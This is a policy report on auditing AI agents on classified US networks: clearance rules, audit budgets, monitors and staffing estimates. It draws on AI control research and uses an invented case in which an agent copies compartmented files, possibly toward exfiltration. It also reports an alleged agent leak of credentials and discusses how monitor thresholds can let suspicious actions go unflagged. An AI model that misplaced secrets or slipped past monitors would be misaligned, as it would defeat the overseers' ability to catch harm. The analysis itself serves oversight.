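# The shortage of security-cleared experts to audit AI systems in defense

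## What does it take to audit an AI system's actions on a classified network?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, searching files or sending messages. When an agency uses one on defense or intelligence material, much of what the agent reads and writes is classified, and so is much of the record of what it did. The people who check that record need both legal permission to see it and the knowledge to understand it. In the United States, two executive orders and the directives under them determine who may see classified material. Demand for people who can do these checks will probably grow. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported on a directive that also calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard the most capable models, and the data centers that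 run them, from foreign adversaries.

### An invented case

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency has to report on how fast a foreign shipyard is building submarines. The analyst has an AI agent on the agency's Top Secret network gather material. In twenty minutes the agent runs searches, opens about sixty documents and copies fourteen of them into a working folder, where it will draft the report. Nine are Top Secret reports on the shipyard, two are unclassified freight records, and three are intercepted messages about a naval radio system. The intercepted messages belong to a compartment, a body of classified information open only to people specifically admitted to it. The agent's account has permission to read the compartment and to write to the working folder, so the copy goes through.

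A monitor is software that runs alongside the agent, scores its actions, and flags suspicious ones for human review. It gives this copy a high score and flags it, because files about a radio system look out of place in a report on a shipyard and more people can open the working folder than can open the compartment.

The copy command looks the same whether the copying was innocent or not. If the messages mention when the radio sets reach the yard, the agent may have copied them because they are good evidence of how many hulls are nearly finished. But it may also have copied files that the report didn't need, put compartmented material where people outside the compartment can open it, or gathered the files there as a step towards getting them off the network.

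An audit is a qualified person's examination of one agent action and its context, ending in a recorded verdict. Here the reviewer would read the analyst's instruction, the agent's log of searches before the copy, the three messages, and the list of people who can open the working folder, then check what the agent did with the files afterwards. Most of the work is examining this context, because the copy itself appears as only one line in a log.

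Research on AI control, which plans for AI systems that may act against their operators, treats review by trusted humans as a scarce resource. The audit budget is the number of audits that the available reviewers can complete in a given period, and the audit rate is the share of all agent actions that a person audits. Suppose the agents in the analyst's office take 20,000 actions a week, the monitor flags 150 of them, and three reviewers complete 50 audits each. The audit budget is then 150 a week, which covers every flagged action, but the audit rate is only 150 / 20,000, or 0.75%. No person reviews the other 19,850 actions, so any harm among them goes unnoticed unless something else reveals it.

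That sum also assumes that any of the three reviewers can take any flagged action. On a classified network this assumption usually fails.

### Levels, eligibility and access

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sorts classified information into three levels by the harm that its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. People who describe material as "above Top Secret" usually mean that it is in a compartment, which adds access requirements but is not a higher level.

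Under the order, a person may see information at any of these levels only if they have been found eligible for access, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

Eligibility, which is what most people mean by a clearance, is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). An agency initiates the case, investigators look into the person's background, and officials adjudicate by weighing the results and deciding, or they accept a finding that another agency has already made. The person then stays under continuous vetting or comes up for reinvestigation. Under reforms now in progress, one tier of investigation supports both Confidential and Secret eligibility, and a higher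 tier supports both Top Secret eligibility and access to the main family of intelligence compartments. Eligibility does not settle which files the person may open.

Access is permission to see classified information, and it requires both eligibility and a need to know. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which later presidents have amended, an eligible employee gets access only to information that the employee needs to know. Need to know is a determination that a person requires particular classified information to do an authorized job. Under the 1995 text, an authorized holder of the information, someone who already has lawful access, makes this determination. The holder must also verify the requester's eligibility and challenge any request that does not look well-founded.

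The Obama administration's order defines access as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. Suppose that in the invented case, nine people can open the analyst's working folder. All nine hold Top Secret eligibility, but only five have been admitted to the compartment. On a plain reading of the definition, the agent's copy has given the other four access that they should not have, so the reviewer cannot clear the copy merely by finding that none of them opened the messages.

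### Compartments and secure rooms

The three messages fall under Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for SCI. Its *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) defines SCI as classified intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes and that must be protected within formal access control systems. An intercepted message is a natural example because, although its content may be dull, anyone who reads it learns that somebody can intercept that radio.

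Eligibility for SCI has its own standards. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) restricts it to US citizens of sound judgment and unquestionable loyalty, whose close relations are not under duress from a foreign power or criminals. Intelligence agencies with polygraph programs may require an examination. The decisions are discretionary and create no rights for the applicant. An agency head can make exceptions to most of the standards after weighing the risk, but only the Director of National Intelligence or a designee can waive the citizenship requirement, and only with a letter of compelling need. Even a highly skilled AI researcher can therefore rarely work on an SCI audit without US citizenship.

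An audit may also need a secure room. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires that people process, store, use and discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF, that meets uniform physical and technical security requirements. (Top Secret material outside SCI does not always need one.) The head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for the head, accredits each SCIF. Unless the agency has obtained a waiver, it must make the SCIF available to other intelligence agencies, so a reviewer from one agency can in principle work in another's. But a reviewer cannot examine a flagged SCI action at home, or in an ordinary office between other jobs, so every such audit takes up a seat in a SCIF.

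If the three odd files described an American sensor still under development instead of a foreign radio, they might belong to a special access program, which places tighter safeguards on a specific class of information than its classification level would normally require. The Obama administration's order lets only a handful of senior officials create such programs, requires them to keep the number to an absolute minimum, and limits the programs to those that a reasonably small number of people will ordinarily have access to. The Department of Defense (DoD) is a large user, and its *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) applies the protection to its most sensitive information on advanced systems, technologies and operations when the threat is exceptional and ordinary security is insufficient, or when a statute requires it. Programs can also have compartments and sub-compartments. Admission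 requires lengthy paperwork separate from the clearance. DoD's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out procedures for submitting and reviewing nomination packages, giving indoctrination briefings, conducting polygraphs, and managing billets, the positions that carry access.

The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, checks how agencies handle classified information. The Obama administration's order gives its director access to special access programs for that purpose, but an agency head may limit access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone if a program is extraordinarily sensitive and vulnerable. A team reviewing an AI system in such a program may not be allowed many more people.

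### Three tests at once

The reviewer of the flagged copy needs a clearance, which here means Top Secret eligibility, eligibility for SCI and signed nondisclosure agreements. The reviewer must also have a need to know that covers the three messages, and admission to their compartment. The third requirement is expertise in judging a machine's work, which the legal conditions for access don't include because they exist to protect information. It is easy to find someone who meets two of these requirements, but the reviewer must meet all three.

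An engineer at the company that built the agent, who knows better than anyone how such systems fail, cannot audit its actions on a classified network without a clearance. Even reading the log is prohibited. The Obama administration's order requires people who extract or summarize classified information to carry its markings over to whatever they write, and a log full of quotations and file titles from a Top Secret network will need the same markings. Showing it to the engineer would be an unauthorized disclosure, with penalties up to removal from the job and loss of access. Whether someone could remove the sensitive content first is a separate problem.

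A security officer with the right clearance and admission to the compartment can open everything. The officer can see that the agent's account had permission to read the messages and that the messages are about radios, but doesn't know whether radio deliveries reveal anything about hull production. The officer perhaps also can't tell whether an odd command in the log is a routine retry or an attempt to change the folder's permissions. Judging the agent's actions requires knowledge of both the intelligence subject and how agents and computer systems behave. The two freight records make the audit harder still because, under the same order, a compilation of unclassified items can be classified if together they reveal an association that none of them reveals alone. Somebody has to notice that the two records together reveal the yard's delivery schedule, which a check of the files one at a time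 would miss.

This failure is worse than the engineer's because it doesn't show up in the statistics. The officer can still record a verdict, so the action counts as audited and raises the audit rate, even though the verdict is a guess. An officer who tends to approve will sign off on harmful copies, while one who tends to refuse will block good work and lead analysts to avoid the review. Pairing the officer with an expert solves the problem only if the expert also has the clearance and the need to know, and each audit then takes the time of two scarce people.

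The last near miss, probably the most frustrating, is an analyst two desks away. She holds the same eligibility, has worked on naval production for years and understands the agent's logs, but she hasn't been admitted to the compartment. She can examine eleven of the fourteen files, but the flag was about the other three. She could ask the authorized holder to admit her, and the holder may well agree, since auditing is an authorized job. But that takes time and covers only these messages, and next week's flag may come from a different compartment with a different holder.

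### Ways around, and where they stop

The rules allow some exceptions. Under the 1995 order in the Federal Register, an agency can give an employee temporary access to a higher level for up to 180 days. The access must be limited to specific information listed in a written record, any other agency whose information is involved must agree, and the agency must not expect the need to recur. For SCI, ODNI allows temporary access for up to a year in national emergencies, in hostilities involving US personnel, or in exceptional circumstances when official functions must go ahead. Officials can also disclose classified intelligence to ineligible people in an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland, when there is too little time (generally less than 12 hours, according to ODNI) for normal channels. These provisions could help with a single alarming flag, but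 they are poorly suited to a weekly stream of flags because that need recurs.

A better answer is to appoint reviewers in advance and admit them to the compartments where the agents work. Nothing in the orders forbids this. In the 2013 version of its instruction on managing special access programs, DoD accepted a material contribution to a program's oversight or execution as grounds for access; DoD (2024) has since reissued the instruction. DoD also has a process for people such as contract auditors and inspectors, which its current policy describes as giving them the information their duties require while limiting the need for detailed briefings. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because a contract auditor can check an invoice while knowing very little about the weapon, whereas a reviewer of the copied messages has to read them.

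A large standing pool faces two further obstacles. First, the 1995 order in the Federal Register requires agencies to keep the number of eligible employees to the minimum that their functions require. Except in agencies where eligibility is a condition of employment, it also prohibits eligibility in excess of actual requirements. An agency can meet that standard if it has a defined audit job to fill, but probably not if it just wants fifty cleared AI engineers in reserve. The second obstacle is the originating agency's control over its information. Suppose the three messages came from a different agency, which marked them as needing its prior authorization before anyone passes them on. The Obama administration's order then bars the analyst's agency from sending them to a central review team in a third agency without the originator's consent.

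If a few reviewers had access to everything, they would know more secrets than almost anyone else in the organization. Compartments exist to prevent this, and it would make the reviewers obvious recruitment targets for foreign intelligence services.

### The verdict, and the budget again

In the invented case, one of the agency's three reviewers luckily has the clearance, the expertise and admission to the compartment. She reads the messages in the SCIF. Two of them give dates on which radio sets reached the shipyard, so they belong in the report. The third describes a fault in the radio's encryption and has no bearing on submarines. She finds that four people outside the compartment can open the working folder. She concludes that the agent had good reason to use the first two messages but not the third, and that it should not have put any of them in that folder. She also records that she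 cannot tell from the log whether the cause was a clumsy search or something worse.

Her colleagues could not have done this audit for her, which changes the earlier calculation. Suppose again that the three reviewers can each do 50 audits a week, and that 100 of the week's 150 flagged actions involve the compartment. She audits 50 of those. The other two reviewers audit the 50 flagged actions outside the compartment and have capacity for 50 more, but they may not open the ones that remain. So 50 flagged actions go unexamined, all of them from the more sensitive material, even though the team has capacity for all 150. The audit rate drops from 0.75% to 0.5%.

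## How much AI work on classified systems needs human review?

The invented office's 20,000 actions a week was a round number, and real numbers are hard to find. DoD, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publishes user counts for its unclassified AI platform. It has apparently never said how many people use AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks, how many agents run there, or how many actions those agents take in a day. Any estimate therefore has to rest on assumptions, and plausible assumptions give anything from about 4,000 actions a day for one office to about 50 million for a department-wide rollout.

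### What runs on which network

Most of the official figures cover GenAI.mil, which DoD opened in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform. James Mazol, a senior research official at the department, said that about half a million of them seem to use generative AI nearly every day. He said the whole department had roughly 80,000 users when the second Trump administration began.

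GenAI.mil is not a classified system. Military Times, in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), placed it at Impact Level 5, a DoD cloud-security standard for sensitive unclassified information. The department is developing and testing its AI tools for classified networks separately. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, wrote instead that GenAI.mil hosts models at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the standards for classified networks. That looks like a mix-up with other agreements, because more than two months later Mazol still described frontier models as yet to spread to the Secret network (SIPRNet), the Top Secret network (JWICS) and special access programs.

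The other agreements date from May 2026. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection and Microsoft. They are to bring advanced AI to networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, where DoD wants it to combine data, show more clearly what is happening in an operation and support decisions. The agreements don't establish that any system has been deployed, and neither DoD nor the companies appear to have published user numbers for these networks since.

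More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper. The platform combines intelligence and targeting data for commanders and runs partly on classified networks. The user figure is the closest available to a count of users on classified networks, but it includes any who never give work to an agent.

DoD also wants AI to help with classification itself. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October on a pilot program for the department's classification processes and its handling of sensitive military information. Marking a document too high would shut out people who could have reviewed an agent's use of it, and marking it too low would expose it to people who should not see it.

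### Chat use and agents that act

A person who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer, though not always carefully, and nothing else happens until they act on it. An agent, however, can take a hundred actions before anyone reviews them.

Official figures show that the average user sends few chat prompts, although the total is large. *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms* (MPost) reports that DoD counted more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in GenAI.mil's first five months. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the average user sent between 15 and 70 prompts, or less than one per working day. Use has probably grown since then.

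The counts of agents are harder to interpret. Harper cited an official's figure from earlier in the year of 100,000 agents created by the workforce on GenAI.mil. In May, MPost reported that the department was supporting "hundreds of thousands" of them, and in July Edwards again gave a figure of more than 100,000. These officials may have been counting different things. All the figures also seem to be totals of agents created, and they don't show how many run on a given day. Many may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions and a folder of documents, which would take few actions on their own.

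Some Army agents take actions themselves. *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, in The Vanguard USA, describes a task force that has trained agents for jobs such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. The agents worked first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then on the Army's part of the DoD network. Human operators check each agent's work and retrain the agent before the two move on to the next task. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that no agent had yet strayed, which is mildly reassuring about agents with very narrow permissions. He wants to loosen the guardrails step by step.

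The Army's Project Griffin would go further, using agents to respond to threats on the network so that a human operator doesn't have to get to a keyboard instantly. The premise is that an enemy might launch thousands of automated attacks at once. Nobody could approve each response in time, so any audit would have to come afterwards.

Time savings can also remove human attention. MeriTalk reports in *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that an agent a Pentagon task force built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. People who spend 100 hours on a job have many chances to notice problems. If the agent now does most of the work, someone has to look for them deliberately.

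Official counts also leave out agents that nobody authorized. *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports on a WIRED investigation into a contractor who allegedly connected a personal coding agent to a Pentagon production environment. The agent reportedly held administrator rights for roughly two months, and it seems to have passed login credentials, along with a map of the network, to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. The environment was on an unclassified network connected to the internet. SIPRNet and JWICS, which are classified, have no internet connection, so doing the same there would be much harder.

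### OpenAI's cleared researchers

The most detailed public account of human oversight in a classified deployment comes from a vendor, OpenAI, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, subject to three limits that OpenAI calls its red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

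OpenAI enforces these limits in several ways. The models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, so the company can keep its own safeguards around them. These include classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs for forbidden uses, which OpenAI runs and updates itself. Cleared OpenAI engineers also work alongside the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

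"In the loop" could mean, for example, that the researchers approve actions before the system takes them, read a sample of logs every week, or only advise the engineers when something odd comes up. OpenAI also writes that they will help improve systems over time, which sounds more like the last of these. The published agreement gives neither the number of researchers nor the share of activity they review, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed either since. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the company's July statement of national security principles repeated the three prohibitions.

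OpenAI argues that these layers protect better than usage policies, which it says other AI companies have mainly relied on. That is plausible for the red lines, since software can scan every exchange and no team of people could. But the red lines cover only a few kinds of misuse by the customer. A classifier built to detect mass surveillance isn't designed to flag an agent that copies three intercepted messages into the wrong folder. A person would have to catch that mistake, and a cleared OpenAI researcher would still need access to the messages' compartment.

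According to a March 2 update, the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. So the arrangement with cleared researchers does not cover the agencies that hold much of the most tightly compartmented material.

The department also has reasons to want fewer interruptions. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes lawsuit records showing that the military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals can be a nuisance when a soldier asks a legitimate question about explosives. But a refusal also stops an action before anyone has to review it, so monitors and people will have more to catch if an agent refuses less.

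### What the June memorandum requires

President Trump signed the directive that DiMolfetta reported on, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on June 5. It replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. It requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff without delay, and it gave them 120 days to update their procurement so that they get new models from several vendors quickly.

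The same memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition is the closest the memorandum comes to a rule on human review, and it does not say how much review is required. On a plain reading, an agency that can open any log and stop any agent meets the definition even if its staff almost never open a log.

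The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no vendor can block the use of an AI system that military or intelligence staff depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant waivers of up to a year.

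Suppose a cleared researcher at a vendor finds that an agent has been gathering files it doesn't need. The researcher can report it, but under these limits the company can't switch the system off on its own, so the audit is useful only if a government official acts on it. It is also unclear how the rule fits with the full discretion that OpenAI says it keeps over its safeguards. If OpenAI updates a classifier and the system starts refusing requests it used to accept, the government might well call the update a material modification.

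### The policies due by October

The memorandum left most of the detail to later documents. Three policies were due within 90 days, by September 3: an update to DoD's directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. By October 3, agencies were to produce a strategy for AI risk management and assurance with baseline security practices, standardize methods for testing and evaluating AI systems, and start on a reserve of outside AI talent. If any of these documents sets how much people must review, it is probably the governance policy or the assurance strategy.

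No public version of any of them appears to have come out by late 2026, but the agencies may have finished them on time. The annex is classified, and White House officials must review the strategy and the testing methods before publication.

The Department of Defense's weapons directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has had the most attention. The version in force since January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. In late July, with a revision still pending, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there was no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. A revised version could add a number, but the directive is about weapons, and an agent that searches intelligence files for an analyst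 would most likely fall outside it. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the 2023 version even if the policy later changes.

One DoD instruction comes close to specifying how much AI work a person must review. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the guidance has been in force since September 8 and treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve every AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. The guidance also requires approved AI services to let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. But it covers only software development, and nothing similar seems to exist for an agent that reads, copies or summarizes intelligence.

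### How supporters and critics read it

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that demand for AI in national security work is surging and that the memorandum speeds up adoption while keeping clear lines of accountability. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, makes the most developed argument for the memorandum. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he argues that it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. As he reads the standard, agencies must test a system before they deploy it, monitor it while it runs, and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to write the main elements into law and fund independent evaluation.

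Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the policy has more in common with the Biden memorandum than the White House admits. He agrees that commanders should be accountable for how their people use AI, but doubts that this administration will carry out the policy in that spirit.

Critics focus on what the memorandum removes. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, describes a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

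The critics have the stronger argument on human review, at least until the missing policies appear. The government has set deadlines and penalties for adoption but hasn't said how much monitoring it requires. Making a commander accountable doesn't fill that gap, because a commander who answers for half a million agent actions a day still needs somebody to review them. In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract terms. Contracts may eventually specify what share of an agent's actions a person must audit, though DoD has not announced any such term.

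### An estimate of the daily volume

Suppose the agent in the invented shipyard case takes 100 actions to complete its task: 25 searches, 60 document openings, and 15 changes, such as copying a file, writing text or altering a setting. Multiplying 100 by the number of people using agents and the number of tasks each person hands to an agent in a day gives the total number of actions per day.

The small deployment is the analyst's office, where 20 people each assign two tasks a day, for a total of 4,000 actions a day, or 20,000 in a five-day week, as before. The medium deployment is a headquarters where 1,000 people each assign five tasks a day. The large deployment has 50,000 people who each assign ten tasks a day, on the assumption that agents on classified networks attract a tenth as many people as use generative AI almost daily on unclassified ones. The last column uses the 0.75% flag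 rate from the invented case.

| Deployment | Tasks a day | Actions a day | Actions that change something | Flagged actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (20 people) | 40 | 4,000 | 600 | 30 |
| Medium (1,000 people) | 5,000 | 500,000 | 75,000 | 3,750 |
| Large (50,000 people) | 500,000 | 50 million | 7.5 million | 375,000 |

Surprisingly few agents could produce these totals. An agent running nonstop at five actions a minute would take 7,200 actions a day. It could do the small office's work in a little over 13 hours. About 70 such agents would match the medium deployment, and about 7,000 would match the large one.

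In September 2026, Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once on an internal platform. If each took five actions a minute around the clock, they would take 216 million actions a day, more than four times the total for the large deployment. The true figure could be well below that, because 30,000 may have been a peak and agents spend time waiting for programs to finish. Still, a deployment of this size is technically possible.

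A shortage of computing power may hold DoD back for a while. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that "we don't have the capacity" as AI goes into everything. The large deployment therefore better describes the next few years than late 2026. The small and medium ones could plausibly exist already.

The weakest assumption is the 100 actions per task. An agent that answers a question from one document might take five, while one that investigates a network intrusion could take thousands, and the totals change in proportion. The totals also depend on what is counted as one action. If a single command copies fourteen files, an agency that counts each file separately will report more actions and a lower audit rate than one that counts the command once.

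### Which of these actions need a person

The lightest standard would be to check only the finished product. Someone would read each report the agent drafts, which means 5,000 readings a day in the medium deployment. The people who asked for the reports would do most of this reading anyway. But someone who sees only a good report on submarines would not learn that the agent had put compartmented messages in an open folder while preparing it.

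Another option is to extend DoD's rule for critical code to everything an agent changes. In the medium deployment, that would mean 75,000 reviews a day, or 75 for each person who uses an agent. Unless most reviews took only seconds, they would use up much of the time the agents save. The rule would also miss harm that an agent does by reading. The 85 searches and openings in each task change nothing, but they determine which secrets the agent can combine in its answer.

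That combination can be more sensitive than its parts, as with the two freight records in the shipyard case. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave MeriTalk the hypothetical example of an AI system that uses maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data to predict which units will struggle over the next 60 days. Somebody therefore has to read the system's answer as well as the log, and know enough to recognize when the answer needs a higher marking than its sources.

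The remaining standard, reviewing only flagged actions, is the most practical because it limits human review to actions that look suspicious. In the medium deployment, there are 3,750 of these a day. But the agency chooses how suspicious an action must look before the monitor flags it, so an agency with too few reviewers can raise the threshold until its staff can handle the flags. To get the large deployment down to 375 flags a day, it would have to set the monitor to flag about one action in 133,000, and at that setting even a copy like the one in the shipyard case might not be flagged.

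## How many people could do the reviewing?

More than four million people hold US security clearances, but they include pilots, guards, linguists and accountants, and few have any experience of checking what an AI agent has done. Those with the right access, expertise and free time are equivalent to an estimated 16 to 3,000 full-time reviewers for the whole US government. The range is so wide because only the first step of the estimate uses a published count, and the rest are assumptions.

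### The 2019 count

The last detailed public count is in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information. Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning they had been briefed into at least some of it. The other 1.3 million had passed vetting but had no current access. Many supported the military in positions that might need access at short notice. Lindy Kyzer, who writes about clearances for a job board, adds that the group includes people who had left cleared jobs but were still eligible.

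The 2019 figures and ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* together give four years of counts, each taken on October 1:

| Year | Eligible | In access | In access at Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,080,728 | 2,840,053 | 1,207,164 |
| 2017 | 4,030,625 | 2,831,941 | 1,194,962 |
| 2018 | 4,074,815 | 2,872,234 | 1,212,088 |
| 2019 | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 | 1,251,958 |

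The last column matters most because a reviewer in a case like the shipyard one needs Top Secret access. The figure in that column stayed close to 1.2 million throughout. At least 38% of the 2019 group were contractors, and the true share is probably higher, since one of the databases ODNI used doesn't record people's employers. An agency that wants reviewers may therefore have to hire them from companies, including some that sell it AI systems.

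In 2019, under 10% of the people eligible for access at the Top Secret level had no current access, compared with about 41% of those eligible at the Confidential or Secret level.

### Counts since 2019

ODNI's 2019 count was still the latest it had released in 2022, according to ClearanceJobs' *how many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022), and nothing in the same form seems to have replaced it. GAO gives a total of about 5.4 million people as of October 1, 2022, about 5 million of them DoD personnel or contractors. This total can't be compared directly with ODNI's, which is more than a million lower, because GAO also counts people who are eligible to hold a sensitive government position, whether or not they can see classified information.

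The only figures for 2026 cover DoD. They come from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming how the government vets its staff. In its supplement for April to June 2026, the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* describes a steady increase in both the people with access to classified information and the people who are eligible for access but don't have it. The council attributes this to a hiring surge in the uniformed military and federal law enforcement. New soldiers and federal agents are unlikely to add many people who can audit AI systems.

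The council's data also include people who have left but remain in the system because they are still eligible. The data exclude four intelligence agencies that DoD oversees: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A lot of compartmented work happens in those agencies, so many of the best-placed reviewers are probably missing from the data.

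ClearanceJobs, the job board that Kyzer writes for, used an earlier edition of the council's chart to put the number of eligible people at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, up from 4.6 million in fiscal 2021. The number in access had stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million for several years. So nearly all the growth was in people who weren't using their clearances, a group that had passed 3 million.

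This is hard to reconcile with the council's description of steady growth in both groups, but the two may cover different periods. An earlier ClearanceJobs report put the number in access at 2.2 million, 300,000 fewer than in fiscal 2021. Later growth may have made up only some of that loss.

Some of the changes in the reported number of cleared people probably reflect record-keeping. ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2023) put DoD's eligible total at 4.86 million, up from 3.6 million two years before, while the number of people using their clearances had fallen by 200,000 since 2020. Hiring alone is unlikely to explain both trends, and a change in record-keeping may account for much of the increase in eligible people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* describes an earlier drop from 5.1 million cleared people in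 2013 to 4.25 million in 2015. ODNI attributed most of the 2015 decrease to DoD's work on the quality of its data.

### GAO's test of the data

The government has had difficulty counting the people who hold clearances. Before ODNI produced its first annual count, one of its officials told a House subcommittee that the government could always check whether a particular person had a clearance, but that counting everyone who had one meant manipulating databases not designed for the purpose, according to testimony reported by the Federation of American Scientists. In 2014, GAO reported that DoD did not consistently update its database when employees left, so the totals ODNI gave Congress were probably too high.

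GAO's December 2025 report tested the data that agencies now send ODNI every quarter, which include the number of cleared people, the investigations under way and how long cases take. GAO chose seven agencies that together report on over 90% of cleared people, and examined 305 statistics for April to June 2024. For most of these statistics, it recalculated the total or average from the agency's records of individual cases and compared the result with the figure ODNI was using.

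GAO found that 118 of the 305 statistics were inaccurate and another 73 were missing, 63% in all. Some of the errors were large. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret cases for contractors in the quarter, but its own records showed 142. Agency officials said they had included decisions from continuous vetting, which ODNI's instructions exclude.

GAO used a simpler test for headcounts. Each agency has to enter the same four numbers (government employees and contractors, at Secret and at Top Secret) in two places on ODNI's form. Five of the seven agencies entered numbers that didn't match between the two places. Of the 28 headcounts, 14 were inaccurate and 10 were missing. The remaining four all came from the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing.

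GAO measured each error by dividing the gap between the two entries by their average. If an agency enters 600 in one place and 1,000 in the other, the gap is 400 and the average is 800, so the error is 50%. Entries of 500 and 1,500 give an error of 100%. Nine of the 14 inaccurate headcounts were off by at least 50%, and three of those by at least 100%.

The bad headcounts matter more because they can't all have come from small agencies. Of the seven agencies in the sample, the General Services Administration passed, and the National Capital Planning Commission, a small planning body, sent no data. The five agencies with mismatched entries must therefore be the remaining five, including the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations. Its parent department, DoD, accounts for about 93% of all cleared people.

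The 63% figure gives every statistic the same weight, and the planning commission alone accounts for 39 of the 73 missing ones. Without it, the share of bad statistics is 152 of 266, or 57%. GAO also selected the agencies and statistics for variety, not at random, so the share may not hold for the whole government. But the test could also miss errors, because an agency that typed the same wrong headcount in both places would have passed.

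GAO's findings do not show that the 2019 count is wrong, because GAO tested the quarterly submissions, while ODNI compiled the count from three clearance databases and removed the duplicates. But the findings are a good reason to round heavily. "About four million eligible" is a safe description, but an increase of a few percent from one year to the next may only reflect bookkeeping. It would be unwise to plan a review team around an exact count from any source.

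### From 1.25 million people to a review team

The estimate starts with the roughly 1.25 million people who had access to Top Secret information in 2019, and assumes that the number is about the same now. All the percentages in the table are also assumptions. Each applies to the people left after the row above it.

| Requirement | Low share | People left | High share | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
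| In access at Top Secret (2019 count) | – | 1,250,000 | – | 1,250,000 |
| Eligible for SCI | 50% | 625,000 | 80% | 1,000,000 |
| Skilled in AI or software security | 1% | 6,250 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Knows the mission the agents work on | 20% | 1,250 | 50% | 25,000 |
| Admitted to the compartments involved | 25% | 313 | 60% | 15,000 |
| Share of working time free for audits | 5% | 16 full-time | 20% | 3,000 full-time |

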